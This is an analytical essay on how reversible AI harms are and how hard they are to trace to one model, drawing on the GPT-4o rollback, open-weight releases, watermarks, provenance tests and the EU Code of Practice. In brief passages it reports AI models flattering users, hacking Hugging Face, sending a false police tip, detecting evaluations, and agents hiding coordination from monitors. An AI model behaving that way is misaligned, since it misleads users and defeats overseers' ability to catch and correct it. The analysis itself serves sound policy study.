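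Separate scales for health, property, rights and elections would let a regulator reject a model that did badly on any of them. The regulator would still need another way to decide what to do when a safeguard improves one score and worsens another. A provider that read every conversation to catch the few users planning an attack might reduce expected deaths, but it would invade the privacy of hundreds of millions of people.

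## Whether the harm can be reversed

Whether a harm can be reversed depends on whether anyone can withdraw the model, whether anyone can undo its effects, and whether anyone will notice in time. Changing what a model does and undoing its effects are separate problems. For example, a provider that reads every conversation to catch attackers can stop tomorrow, but its users can't get back the privacy they have already lost. Nobody will try to change the model or undo its effects until someone notices that something is wrong.

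It can be easy to withdraw a model but hard to repair the harm it has done, or the other way around. If a company publishes a model for anyone to download, and the model tends to put a particular small error into spreadsheets, nobody can withdraw every copy, but accountants can correct the spreadsheets. The faulty medical update is easy to withdraw, but the injuries it causes are hard to undo, and the update will stay in use if no doctor connects them with the chatbot.

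### "Extraordinary effort, resources, or time"

The Code of Practice's reversibility test applies to a model's effects. In Zacherl's edition, a risk is difficult or impossible to reverse if it creates lasting changes that are permanent or need "extraordinary effort, resources, or time" to remedy. Any one of these is enough, so harm that would be cheap to repair but take twenty years would qualify. Difficulty of reversal is only a contributing characteristic, so a risk can be systemic without it.

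The Code doesn't define "extraordinary", and whether the word applies depends a lot on how many repairs people have to make. Suppose a technician needs an hour to replace a faulty device. A hospital with a hundred of these devices could finish within weeks. A health service with two million devices and 500 technicians, each working 1,600 hours a year, would need two and a half years. A job that large isn't routine, even though each repair is. Wide use of a model can therefore make a harm harder to reverse even if each person's share of it is minor.

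It is also unclear what counts as a remedy. A bank can return stolen money with interest, which leaves the customer roughly where they started. A court can compensate a patient whose kidneys have failed but can't restore the kidneys. If compensation counts as a remedy, very few harms are irreversible, so the test makes more sense if a remedy has to restore what people lost.

The Code's reporting rules use a weaker standard. A provider must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has "resolved" a serious incident, which means correcting the harm if possible and dealing with the related risks. The words "if possible" are necessary, because otherwise a provider could never finish reporting a death. But they also mean that a provider can resolve an incident without reversing the harm.

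### Five days in April 2025

Some models are easy to withdraw, such as the ChatGPT update that OpenAI reversed in 2025. The update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

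OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Fewer people probably talked to the updated version, since it was available for only a few days.

OpenAI acknowledged that the update could encourage people's doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. Restoring the old version did not help anyone who had already resigned from a job or stopped taking a medicine because the chatbot approved. Nobody knows how many people did such things. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 100 million people used the update and one in 100,000 made a serious mistake because of it, that would be 1,000 people.

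A provider can sometimes undo part of the harm by contacting the people affected. If someone was told on Monday, because of the faulty medical update, that two medicines were safe together, a warning on Tuesday might reach them before they took the second one. This works for a specific false statement, but it would be much harder to write a useful warning to everyone a chatbot had agreed with too readily.

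OpenAI could also have caught the problem before the release. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI trusted these results over its testers and later called this the wrong decision. None of the automated tests used to approve the release measured sycophancy, and asking users what they like is a poor way to detect flattery. User feedback had probably also helped cause the problem, because the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training.

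Once the update was public, OpenAI noticed the problem quickly, probably because flattery is easy to see in a single conversation. Other faults are harder to spot. Anthropic took eleven months to find the gap in one of its filters for chemical and biological weapons. A provider can also be slow to act on a fast-moving problem. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could have reacted sooner to prevent its models from hacking Hugging Face (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

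When a provider is slow to notice harm, the Code's reporting deadlines also start later. The ten days for reporting a death, for example, start only when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, so a death could go unreported for years without the provider missing the deadline. Providers that sign the Code must monitor their models after release, which should help, but those that monitor badly will tend to report late.

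### When nobody can recall the model

OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o because ChatGPT runs on servers that the company controls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) explains that a developer cannot roll back a model this way after publishing its weights, which make up most of its parameters. Websites can remove the files, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep it or share it elsewhere.

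Microsoft has experienced this at least twice. In 2024, its researchers released the language model WizardLM 2, and the company deleted it a few hours later because the researchers had missed a required safety test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and that it spread across the internet.

The following year, Microsoft (2025) released VibeVoice, which turns text into speech, and removed part of its code eleven days later after finding that people had used it in ways the company hadn't intended. AEmotion Studio's *vibevoice-models*, a third-party collection, offers the models with the missing code restored from another copy. Microsoft's licence allows this, so the company would have had trouble recalling the code even if it had known where every copy was.

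These cases show how quickly a developer can lose control of a model, but not that either model did serious harm. The developer loses much more than the power to delete files. A company that hosts its own model can limit how much each person uses it, investigate suspicious accounts, cut off attackers and improve the safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer loses all of these powers over every downloaded copy. Other people can remove the safeguards, retrain the model and pass it on without the developer knowing.

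Harm also becomes harder to notice once people can download a model. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), developers cannot centrally monitor how people use downloaded copies. They can hide identifying signals in a model to help trace modified versions, but these signals are hard to preserve when others can alter the model. They can also look for misuse of similar models that companies host themselves, which may show what kinds of misuse to expect, but not how common misuse is among people using downloaded copies.

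Under the Code's definition, monitoring runs from a model's release until the provider stops making it available. This fits badly when copies keep circulating afterwards. If Microsoft had released WizardLM 2 under these rules, the monitoring period could have ended within hours, while other people were still sharing the model.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that checks before release matter more because release is permanent. Downloadable models can be nearly as capable as the best hosted ones. gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in August 2025, scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

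Developers often defend a release by arguing that its marginal risk is small because similar models are already available. Bengio and colleagues warn that these small additions can build up. Ten releases that each raised the total risk by 5 per cent would together raise it by 63 per cent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Each developer could truthfully say its own model added little, and nobody could withdraw any of the ten.

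### A weakness that was always there

Withdrawing a model doesn't help if the danger comes from something the model has discovered. Encryption protects data with mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful amount of time. Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered weaknesses in part of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, the companies explained that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed (Anthropic, 2026).

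OpenAI and Anthropic say the weaknesses in cryptographic standards "aren't an immediate threat to the public". Three days earlier, the NSA and two other US government offices had said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use. Nobody has publicly named the affected standards. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that it is also unclear whether the discoveries only weaken those standards or break them completely. No one has reported an attack that uses the discoveries.

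Deleting both companies' models would leave the weaknesses in place for someone else to find. The companies have restricted access to their findings and aren't publishing their methods, which should give defenders more time. The remedy is to replace the affected cryptography with post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. According to the joint statement, these standards rely on different mathematics and don't share the newly found weaknesses. Both companies now plan to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

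Most organisations will probably take longer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the post-quantum standards. Its *Quantum Computers May Put Internet Traffic at Risk* explains that an organisation must first find out where it uses encryption, then plan the change with its suppliers, who need years to build new algorithms into their products. Some equipment can't accept the update. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA warned that buying unsuitable systems now could lead to costly hardware replacement later.

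They also report that an executive order gave US agencies until 2030 and 2031 to change the two main uses of cryptography in their most important systems, and until 2035 to finish the whole transition. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) puts the deadline for the whole transition at 2030, which is still more than three years away.

A change on this scale would probably meet the Code's test for "extraordinary" time. But governments and companies were already planning it because of quantum computers, so the new discoveries account for only part of the cost and mainly make the change more urgent.

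The new standards may themselves need replacing. A few days earlier, Anthropic had published separate research saying it was "somewhat less confident" that the mathematics behind two of them would hold up in the long term, although it found no practical way to break either. Otto reports that the NSA now stresses how easily organisations can replace their cryptography, as well as how strong it is. A hospital that buys equipment able to switch between standards should be able to correct the next weakness much faster.

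Changing the standard protects only data encrypted with the new one. Someone can copy encrypted messages today and read them once a way to decrypt them exists, which NIST calls "harvest now, decrypt later". The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. NIST is describing the danger from quantum computers, but the same would apply to a mathematical weakness that someone later turned into a practical attack.

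Suppose a clinic sends a patient's encrypted genetic records to a laboratory in 2026, switches to a new encryption standard in 2029, and somebody learns to break the old one in 2036. Anyone who copied the records in 2026 could then read them, although the patient may need them to stay private for another forty years. The clinic can re-encrypt its own copy but not the stolen one. A credit card number sent the same day would be harmless by 2036 because the card would have expired.

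The delay matters less when cryptography protects a login. If a website stops accepting the old method in 2029, an attacker who learns to forge those logins in 2036 gains little. How much of the damage a new standard can repair therefore depends on which kind of cryptography is affected, and neither the companies nor the government has made that public.

### What the ability to change course is worth

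Keeping a decision reversible usually means giving something up, such as income from a release that the provider postpones. Two papers from 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, explain when this is worthwhile. They consider decisions such as whether to build on wild land. If people leave the land alone this year, they can still build next year, but if they build now and then learn how valuable the land was, they can't restore it. When more information is on its way, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value. This holds even for people who don't mind taking risks.

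Suppose a model would earn its provider 10 in each of two periods and has a 20 per cent chance of proving harmful. If the provider can't withdraw a harmful model, the harm costs 80. If the provider can withdraw it after the first period, doing so limits the cost of the harm to 10 but forfeits the second period's earnings.

| Choice | Result if the model is safe (80%) | Result if it is harmful (20%) | Average |
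|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way to withdraw | 20 | 20 − 80 = −60 | 4 |
| Wait one period, then release only if safe | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Release now, withdraw if harmful | 20 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 16 |

Waiting is worth 8, twice as much as a permanent release now. A provider that compared a permanent release only with no release would miss this and go ahead, because 4 is more than zero. Being able to withdraw the model raises the value of an immediate release from 4 to 16. On these numbers, a provider should be reluctant to publish weights if it could offer the same model through its own servers.

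Waiting has value only because of what the provider learns. If it learned nothing, it would face the same risk a period later with only one period of earnings left. A release would then be worth 10 − 0.2 × 80 = −6, so the provider would do better to abandon the model and earn nothing.

The table assumes that waiting always reveals the harm. If tests during the wait caught only half of harmful models, waiting would be worth 1 (0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × (10 − 80)). Waiting would be better than a permanent release only if the tests caught more than about 71 per cent. The last row also assumes that someone notices the harm in time. If nobody did, a model the provider could withdraw would be worth 4, the same as one it couldn't withdraw.

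### Three objections

Some harms appear only when people use a model, so a provider may learn very little by keeping it in a laboratory. OpenAI similarly wrote, after its experience with GPT-4o, that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when someone is testing them, which makes laboratory tests less reliable.

A provider can reduce this problem by first releasing the model to a small group. Suppose it offers the model to a tenth of its users on its own servers, so that it earns 1 in the first period and loses 1 if the model is harmful. If the trial reveals whether the model is harmful, the plan is worth 1 − 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.8, slightly more than waiting. But OpenAI's small trial of the GPT-4o update missed the problem. A small trial would also miss harms that depend on large numbers of users or many years of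 use, such as the slow decline of institutions.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a different objection in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), that precautions can also cause irreversible harm. If a model would help doctors diagnose a fatal disease, some patients it could have saved will die while the provider waits. The table counts the earnings lost in the first period but no permanent loss from delay. If delay also caused a permanent loss of 5, waiting would be worth 3, and releasing the model immediately would be the better choice even with no way to withdraw it.

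The cryptographic discoveries are an example of this. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If the companies had waited a year to look for weaknesses, people would probably have spent that year sending more sensitive data under the old standards. Safety rules can also be hard to undo, and Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

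Sunstein's objection is a reason to count the harms of delay, but it doesn't make every delay as serious as every release. A company that loses a year's revenue can usually earn more later, so that loss is much easier to recover from than an epidemic. A delay that leads to deaths needs a much stronger justification than one that only reduces revenue.

Dependence can also make withdrawal harmful. A hospital that has reduced its pharmacy staff because a chatbot answers most questions may be in serious trouble if the provider switches the chatbot off. In the example, if withdrawing a harmful model causes an extra harm of 40 because people depend on it, the average value of a release that the provider can withdraw falls from 16 to 8, no better than waiting. If the extra harm is more than 60, the provider does less damage by leaving the harmful model in place.

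Cryptography has the same problem, because switching off every old algorithm at once would disable equipment that people still need. The NSA suggests using larger versions of established algorithms as a temporary measure for systems that can't yet change. AI providers could keep an older model available while customers switch, as long as it doesn't have the same fault. Hospitals could practise working without the model for a day each year, which would also show them how much they depend on it.

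A provider can withdraw a model most easily in its first weeks, when few people depend on it, but slow harms are hardest to see then. By the time the evidence is clear, hospitals may have arranged their work around the model. A hospital that runs its own downloaded copy can keep using it after the provider shuts the model down, but will have to install any corrections itself.

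## Why harm is hard to trace to one model

A hospital that runs its own copy of a model has often retrained it on local records and connected it to other software. If the copy then gives a patient dangerous advice, the cause may be the original model, the retraining, the software around it or the way staff used the answer. Attribution means assigning a harm, or a share of it, to a particular model or provider. It runs into four separate problems:

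- Identification: nobody may know which model produced an output.
- Counterfactual: another model might have done the same damage if this one hadn't existed.
- Statistics: a harm may appear only as a slightly higher rate across a population, so nobody can pick out the victims.
- Interaction: a harm may come from several systems that each work properly alone.

The faulty medical update avoids nearly all of this, but most society-wide harms are messier.

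### Which model was it?

Users see the name of a product but usually can't see which model is behind it. The product may send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, and its maker may change supplier without telling anyone. Model output is also partly random, so asking the same question again may not produce the same answer. A few months later, the version that produced the answer may no longer be available. The best evidence is usually a log of the question, the answer, the date and the exact model version.

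In Zacherl's edition of the Code of Practice, a provider reporting a serious incident must identify the model involved, describe the chain of events and analyse the outputs that led to the harm. The drafters recognised that this information is often scattered and may disappear before the provider learns of the incident, so providers have to keep track of it in advance. But providers have no logs for copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

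Without logs, researchers can compare the behaviour of a suspect model and its possible parent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave both models the same random prompts and counted how often they continued with the same word. They inferred that the suspect descended from the other model only if the two agreed clearly more often than the suspect did with unrelated models. Across more than 600 models, the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the true descendants, and 90 to 95 per cent of its matches were correct.

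In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) look for inherited mistakes, much as scholars use copying errors to work out which manuscript a scribe copied. They choose 40 multiple-choice questions that the parent model reliably gets wrong in an unusual way, then put them to a model suspected of deriving from it. The test identified 87.8 per cent of related models and wrongly matched 1 per cent of unrelated ones. The related models included fine-tuned copies, merges with other models, and distilled models, which are trained on another model's outputs.

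At the same error rate, four earlier methods found only 7 to 19 per cent. One of them was Nikolić and colleagues' test, which had done so well on its own benchmark. Much of the gap seems to come from formatting. When every model received plain text, instead of some receiving a chat format, the best of the older methods found about 82 per cent and Stemma about 90. A provenance test can apparently look excellent or nearly useless depending on the suspect model's setup.

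Even at a 1 per cent error rate, an investigator who compared one suspect with 300 unrelated models would expect three false matches. The rate itself is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues had only 672 unrelated pairs, and 1 per cent of those is six or seven. They counted any two models from the same family as related, so a match doesn't show whether a fault began in the parent or in a later version. They also assumed nobody was trying to disguise the model, and they advise against using the test as the sole basis for attribution.

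Two models can behave alike without either being a copy of the other. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that independently trained models with similar data sometimes resemble each other more than a parent resembles its real descendant. The paper's test avoids this problem by using the order of the parent's training data, which developers normally shuffle at random. Models memorize examples from late in training slightly better than earlier ones, and an unrelated model should not show better recall of the examples that came late in the parent's training. For all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models, the chance of such a strong pattern arising by accident was around one in 100 million or less.

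This test can work even from text alone. A few hundred tokens (words or parts of words) may be enough if the developer repeats the last part of its own model's training several times with the data in a different order. This is probably the most convincing of the three tests, but it requires training records that a developer has little reason to volunteer if its model may have caused a disaster.

### What a watermark can prove

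Providers can also mark what their models produce. *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (European Commission, 2026) introduces a voluntary code with practical steps for meeting the AI Act's transparency duties, which took effect on 2 August 2026. In the usual kind of text watermark, a secret key makes the model slightly more likely to choose certain words where several would do, and a detector with the same key counts how often those words appear (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, *Watermarks Without Verification*, 2026). Google uses the SynthID-Text method in Gemini, and Anthropic uses a version of it in every Claude model released after 2 August.

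The watermark survives light editing. In *ByteMark* (2026), SynthID still separated watermarked text from human text almost perfectly after a program had randomly deleted about 15 per cent of the words. Paraphrasing is much more damaging. *VOW* (2026) found no watermark that remained reliably detectable after another model had paraphrased the text. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), paraphrasing removed the watermark from 58 of the 59 texts in which a research version of SynthID had initially detected it.

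That research version had detected only about 20 per cent of marked texts to begin with. This can be consistent with the near-perfect separation in *ByteMark*, because marked texts may score higher than human-written ones almost every time and still fall below the threshold for a firm answer.

False alarms matter more if someone wants to use a watermark as evidence. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, tested detectors that should wrongly flag 1 per cent of unmarked content, and found false-alarm rates above 40 per cent for some keys and kinds of content. This is partly because many of the guarantees hold only on average across all possible keys. If nine keys in ten never flag human writing and the tenth flags 10 per cent of it, the average is 1 per cent, but a provider uses only one key, which may be the tenth. The SynthID detector has a different weakness. Its designers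 set its threshold using sample texts, and it exceeded its promised error rate on Python code with every key tested.

One proposed repair for watermarks of the first kind is a much stricter threshold. If the average false-alarm rate across all keys is 1 in 40,000, then at most one key in 200 can have a rate above 1 in 200. But the detector then misses more marked text. This repair doesn't work for detectors that depend on sample texts, as SynthID's apparently does.

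A correct match can also prove less than people expect. Text that a person wrote and Claude lightly edited carries the mark too. The mark identifies whoever holds the key, usually a provider, but not necessarily the model or customer involved. When Nemecek and colleagues tested the published version of SynthID on computer code, detection was close to chance, so it would probably do little to help trace malicious software. Outsiders can't check the systems companies actually use. Images are difficult too, and *SynthID-Image* (2025), which describes the system that marks all of Google's AI-generated images, calls robust watermarking extremely challenging.

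Logs would often be better evidence, because paraphrasing a text doesn't change the provider's record of the original. But the law firm Freshfields notes that the final marking code makes internal logging optional, whereas the first draft required it "where necessary".

### Three chatbots and a bank run

Knowing which model produced an output doesn't settle whether the model made a difference. Suppose three chatbots each falsely tell their users that a bank is about to fail. Each leads 100,000 customers to withdraw their money, which is enough to close the bank on its own. If any one of the chatbots had not made the claim, the bank would still have failed. The ordinary test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without a given cause. By that test, each provider can truthfully claim that its model changed nothing, even though the bank would have survived if none of the three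 had made the claim.

Economists have a way of dividing such a result, called the Shapley value after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Line the models up in every possible order and record what each one adds when its turn comes:

Share of model *i* = average over all orders of [harm with *i* and the models before it − harm with only the models before it]

There are six ways to order three models. In each order, the first model closes the bank and the other two add nothing. Every model comes first in two of the six orders, so each gets a one-third share.

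The shares always add up to the whole harm, but the amounts assigned by the ordinary test may not. Suppose instead that the bank fails only if all three chatbots spread the rumour. The bank would have survived if any one of them had not spread it, so the test assigns the whole harm to each of the three providers, for a total of three times the actual harm.

| | Any one chatbot is enough | All three are needed |
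|---|---|---|
| Effect of silencing one | None | The bank survives |
| Total that the ordinary test assigns | 0% | 300% |
| Shapley share of each | One third | One third |
| What would have prevented the failure | Silencing all three | Silencing any one |

The last row shows that Shapley shares are a poor guide to prevention, though they are useful for dividing a bill after the event. The shares are the same in both cases, but a regulator could save the bank in one case by acting against a single provider and in the other only by acting against all three.

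Dividing responsibility for harm among several models also works badly when only one of them was used. If a criminal uses one model to write malicious software, and two others could have written it equally well, it would be odd to assign two thirds of the harm to the unused models. Most people would say the first model helped to cause the attack. Still, its provider could argue that refusing the request would have achieved nothing, and that argument affects what a provider should do before a release, when nobody has used any of the models yet. Anthropic and OpenAI's separate discoveries of cryptographic weaknesses raise the same issue, since holding back one company might have given defenders very little extra time.

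### Small additions and a moving baseline

Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what people can already do without it. Measuring it means asking the counterfactual question, whether a harm would happen without the model, in advance. This is sensible because blocking a model that adds no danger deprives people of its benefits without making anyone safer. But it is hard to choose the baseline, or what counts as already possible.

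In the earlier example, ten releases each raise the risk by 5 per cent and together take it from 100 to 163. The tenth takes it from 155 to 163, which is also a 5 per cent rise, so a regulator who refused only models that added more than 10 per cent would approve all ten.

The regulator could keep the baseline at 100 instead. The first release would bring the total to 105 and pass, but the second would bring it to 110.25 and fail, even though the two models add the same percentage. This stops the drift but favours whoever releases first. Dividing the 63-point increase equally would give each provider 6.3 points, which is fairer but can't be calculated until all ten models are out.

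The moving baseline is right in some cases. If the ten models are perfect substitutes, the first adds 5 per cent and the rest add nothing, so the total stops at 105. The argument therefore depends on whether later models give attackers anything new, such as a lower price or better results, and on the earlier models remaining available, as downloadable ones will.

AI companies have written this reasoning into their policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to reduce its safeguards if a rival released a highly capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm the release, judge that reducing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the reduction. It would also have to remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy contained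 a similar clause, on the grounds that the company's own addition to the risk would then be small.

OpenAI's conditions are fairly demanding, and the last one prevents it from becoming the least careful company, but its standard can still fall a long way. If its safeguards were rated 10 and a rival's were rated 4, OpenAI could lower its own to just above 4. If another company later released a comparable model with safeguards rated 2, the limit would fall to just above 2. The least careful developer would then set the minimum for every company with such a clause.

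### Do reference models stop the drift?

The Code of Practice also compares models with one another, but more strictly. A provider can skip some work, such as finding independent evaluators or publishing a summary of its risk report, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference on tests of general and dangerous abilities, within a negligible margin of error. The provider must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause the harm in question.

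The Code lets providers disregard minor increases in ability over a reference model if they don't materially raise the risk. This could bring back the problem of the ten releases if each model served as the reference for the next, but the conditions on reference models mostly prevent that. A reference must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result that the provider reported to the AI Office. A model that skipped part of the assessment because it was compared with a reference hasn't met the second condition, so on the most natural reading it can't become a reference itself. This isn't explicit in the Code, however, and a provider might argue that it did everything the Code required for that model.

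The exception for older models matters little at the frontier, because the strongest models of late 2026 would score far above anything from mid-2025. A provider must also know the reference model in detail. The Code assumes that a provider knows its own models this well, but assumes it for other models only if the provider has all the information a full assessment would require, including the parameters. A rival's closed model will therefore rarely qualify, so a provider can't easily use a competitor's low standards as an excuse under the Code, as it can under the company policies. If a reference model later turns out to be unsafe, providers that relied on it have six months to find another or complete the work they skipped.

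These conditions work better against a long series of small steps by one provider than against risk that accumulates across providers. Ten companies could each release a model as safe as its own reference, and the comparison would not include their combined risk. The reference level of risk can also rise, because a model riskier than the last one becomes a new reference if it passes a full assessment, and the provider writes the criteria for passing.

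The Code's security exemption has a looser condition. A provider need not protect a model against theft if a more capable one can already be downloaded, even if the downloadable model has never passed any assessment. A single careless release can therefore end the duty for every model that is less capable overall, including one that is better at something dangerous, such as designing toxins.

### About 1,960 cases and no identifiable victims

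Some harms can't be traced to a particular output or model release. Suppose half of a country's population uses chatbots, and using one raises the rate of severe depression by 4 per cent. The country has 100,000 new cases a year. If the two halves would otherwise have had equal numbers of cases, users have about 50,980 and non-users about 49,020, so chatbots account for the difference of about 1,960.

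With *p* as the share of people exposed and *RR* as the relative risk (the rate among exposed people divided by the rate among the others), the general formula is:

Share of all cases due to exposure = p(RR − 1) / [1 + p(RR − 1)] = 0.02 / 1.02 ≈ 1.96%

For one chatbot user who has become depressed, the chance that the chatbot was responsible is:

Probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR = 0.04 / 1.04 ≈ 3.8%

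The chatbot therefore probably didn't cause any particular user's illness, even though it caused about 1,960 of the 50,980 users' illnesses. The probability that it caused a particular user's illness passes 50 per cent, a common standard of proof in civil courts, only if exposure more than doubles the rate. Increasing the number of users doesn't change this probability, because *p* doesn't appear in the second formula. If chatbots reached twice as many people, they would cause nearly twice as many cases, but the probability for each ill user would still be 3.8 per cent.

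The second formula assumes that chatbots never prevent a case of depression. For every 100 users who would have become depressed without chatbots, chatbots might protect six and cause depression in ten others. The overall rate would again rise by 4 per cent, but the chance that a depressed user was one of those ten would be 10 in 104, or nearly 10 per cent. The two situations can't be told apart from the overall rate.

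Researchers would also have to show that the 4 per cent difference exists. They would need about 20,000 cases for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance. A large country has enough cases, but if users were already slightly lonelier, that alone could produce a 4 per cent difference. A randomised trial would avoid this problem, but it would have to be enormous and last for years. And once nearly everyone uses chatbots, the few who don't will be too unusual to make a good comparison group.

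These cases might never reach a regulator. Under the Code, a provider must report serious harm to a person's health if its model led to the harm, directly or indirectly, or if the provider suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that it did. The Code sets no numerical threshold for that phrase, but 3.8 per cent would probably be too low. A provider could therefore comply with the reporting rule without reporting any of the 1,960 cases. It would be more likely to find them by monitoring patterns across all its users.

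### Harm without a faulty part

Harm can come from the way models interact even when none of them is faulty, so a search for the faulty model may find nothing. A hospital might use two AI agents. One cancels any medicine order that staff haven't confirmed within an hour, to clear out mistakes. The other sends nurses the confirmation requests in batches every two hours, to limit interruptions. Both agents do what their makers promised, but the first cancels many orders before nurses see the requests to confirm them.

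Testing either agent alone would reveal nothing wrong. Changing either one would solve the problem, so each is fully responsible by the ordinary test of causation, while Shapley shares would assign half the responsibility to each. Neither result shows that the companies that made the agents made a mistake. The hospital is perhaps the best candidate for blame because it chose to combine the agents, but when agents interact on the open internet, there may be no one who chose to combine them.

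Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that individually safe agents can combine into an unsafe system. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since twenty agents form 190 pairs and a thousand form almost 500,000, not counting larger groups. Records of the agents' messages may not be enough to trace the harm either. They warn that agents can hide coordination in messages that look innocent, even to someone who can read all of them.

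Tools can create the same difficulty within a single product. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes a chatbot that receives a question about a school shooting, then searches for a map of a particular school and for nearby gun shops. Each search would be unremarkable on its own. The product does not connect them because its designer removed the memory between steps, so Hilbert places more of the responsibility on the designer than on the model's developer.

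Hilbert argues more broadly that people make deliberate choices at every stage, from the goal a model learns to pursue to the way a company deploys it, so nobody can escape responsibility just because the output was unpredictable. That is a good reply to the claim that the machine alone is to blame, but Hilbert accepts that it only identifies the contributors and doesn't establish how much each contributed. If one company supplies the data, a second trains the model, a third fine-tunes it, a fourth deploys it and a user then does harm, each one's share is hard to prove. It is also hard to connect a harmful answer to a specific design decision inside a model with billions of parameters.

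Common sense doesn't provide a neutral way to divide causal responsibility between an AI system and its user either. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in Britain and the United States about a fictional user who told an AI system to make money, and the system then hacked into bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the AI's causal role at 80 and the user's at 42. When the user had ordered the hacking, the ratings were 62 for the AI and 82 for the user.

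People rated each party separately, so the ratings aren't shares, but they changed with how the story divided up the parties. Adding the developer lowered the user's causal rating but not the AI's. When the researchers split the AI into a language model and the agent software that acted on its behalf, people considered the agent software more of a cause. In a real dispute, the result might depend partly on whether a lawyer described the product as one system or two. Judging who caused the harm was also easier in the experiment than in most real cases, because people were told what everyone had done.

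### A false tip and a week of outages

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on several real websites. The police marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little damage.

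The false tip was comparatively easy to trace to one model. Anthropic was running the model itself and could presumably check its own records. Without the model's action there would have been no tip, and there is no sign that a rival's model would have sent one. Finding a single message required no statistics, and nothing suggests that several systems were needed to produce it. Even so, Anthropic took two months to detect and report what had happened, a delay that the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). The police had the message but apparently had no way of knowing that it came from an AI model. If someone had sent it using a downloaded copy of a model, the police might never have found out.

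The outages of November 2026 were much more disruptive and much harder to explain. Between 11 and 17 November, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said AI hadn't caused its failure.

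Five large outages in one week could be a coincidence. If they happened independently and averaged one a week, the chance of five or more in a given week would be about 0.4 per cent. The chance of at least one such week in a year would be about 17 per cent. The true average is unknown, and a lower one would make coincidence much less likely. The calculation shows only that a cluster is weak evidence of a common cause when people notice it first and look for an explanation afterwards.

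The NSA's outage had one indirect link to AI. AI tools have been finding software flaws faster than before, so organisations are rushing to install patches, and a rushed patch can itself break something. The US director of national intelligence attributed the outage to this kind of patching. In that account, no model malfunctioned, and finding the flaws was useful. An investigator might still identify the patch that caused the outage, the flaw it fixed and perhaps the model that found the flaw. But that wouldn't establish whether the model had done more harm than good, because an attacker might have found the same flaw and caused a worse outage.

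## Who answers for harm with many sources

An engineer who traces an outage to a rushed patch may have learned enough to prevent the next one, but a court still has to decide whether anyone owes compensation. In American and English civil cases, a person claiming negligence must show that the defendant didn't take reasonable care and that the harm would not have happened if they had. The standard of proof is "more likely than not", a probability above 50 per cent.

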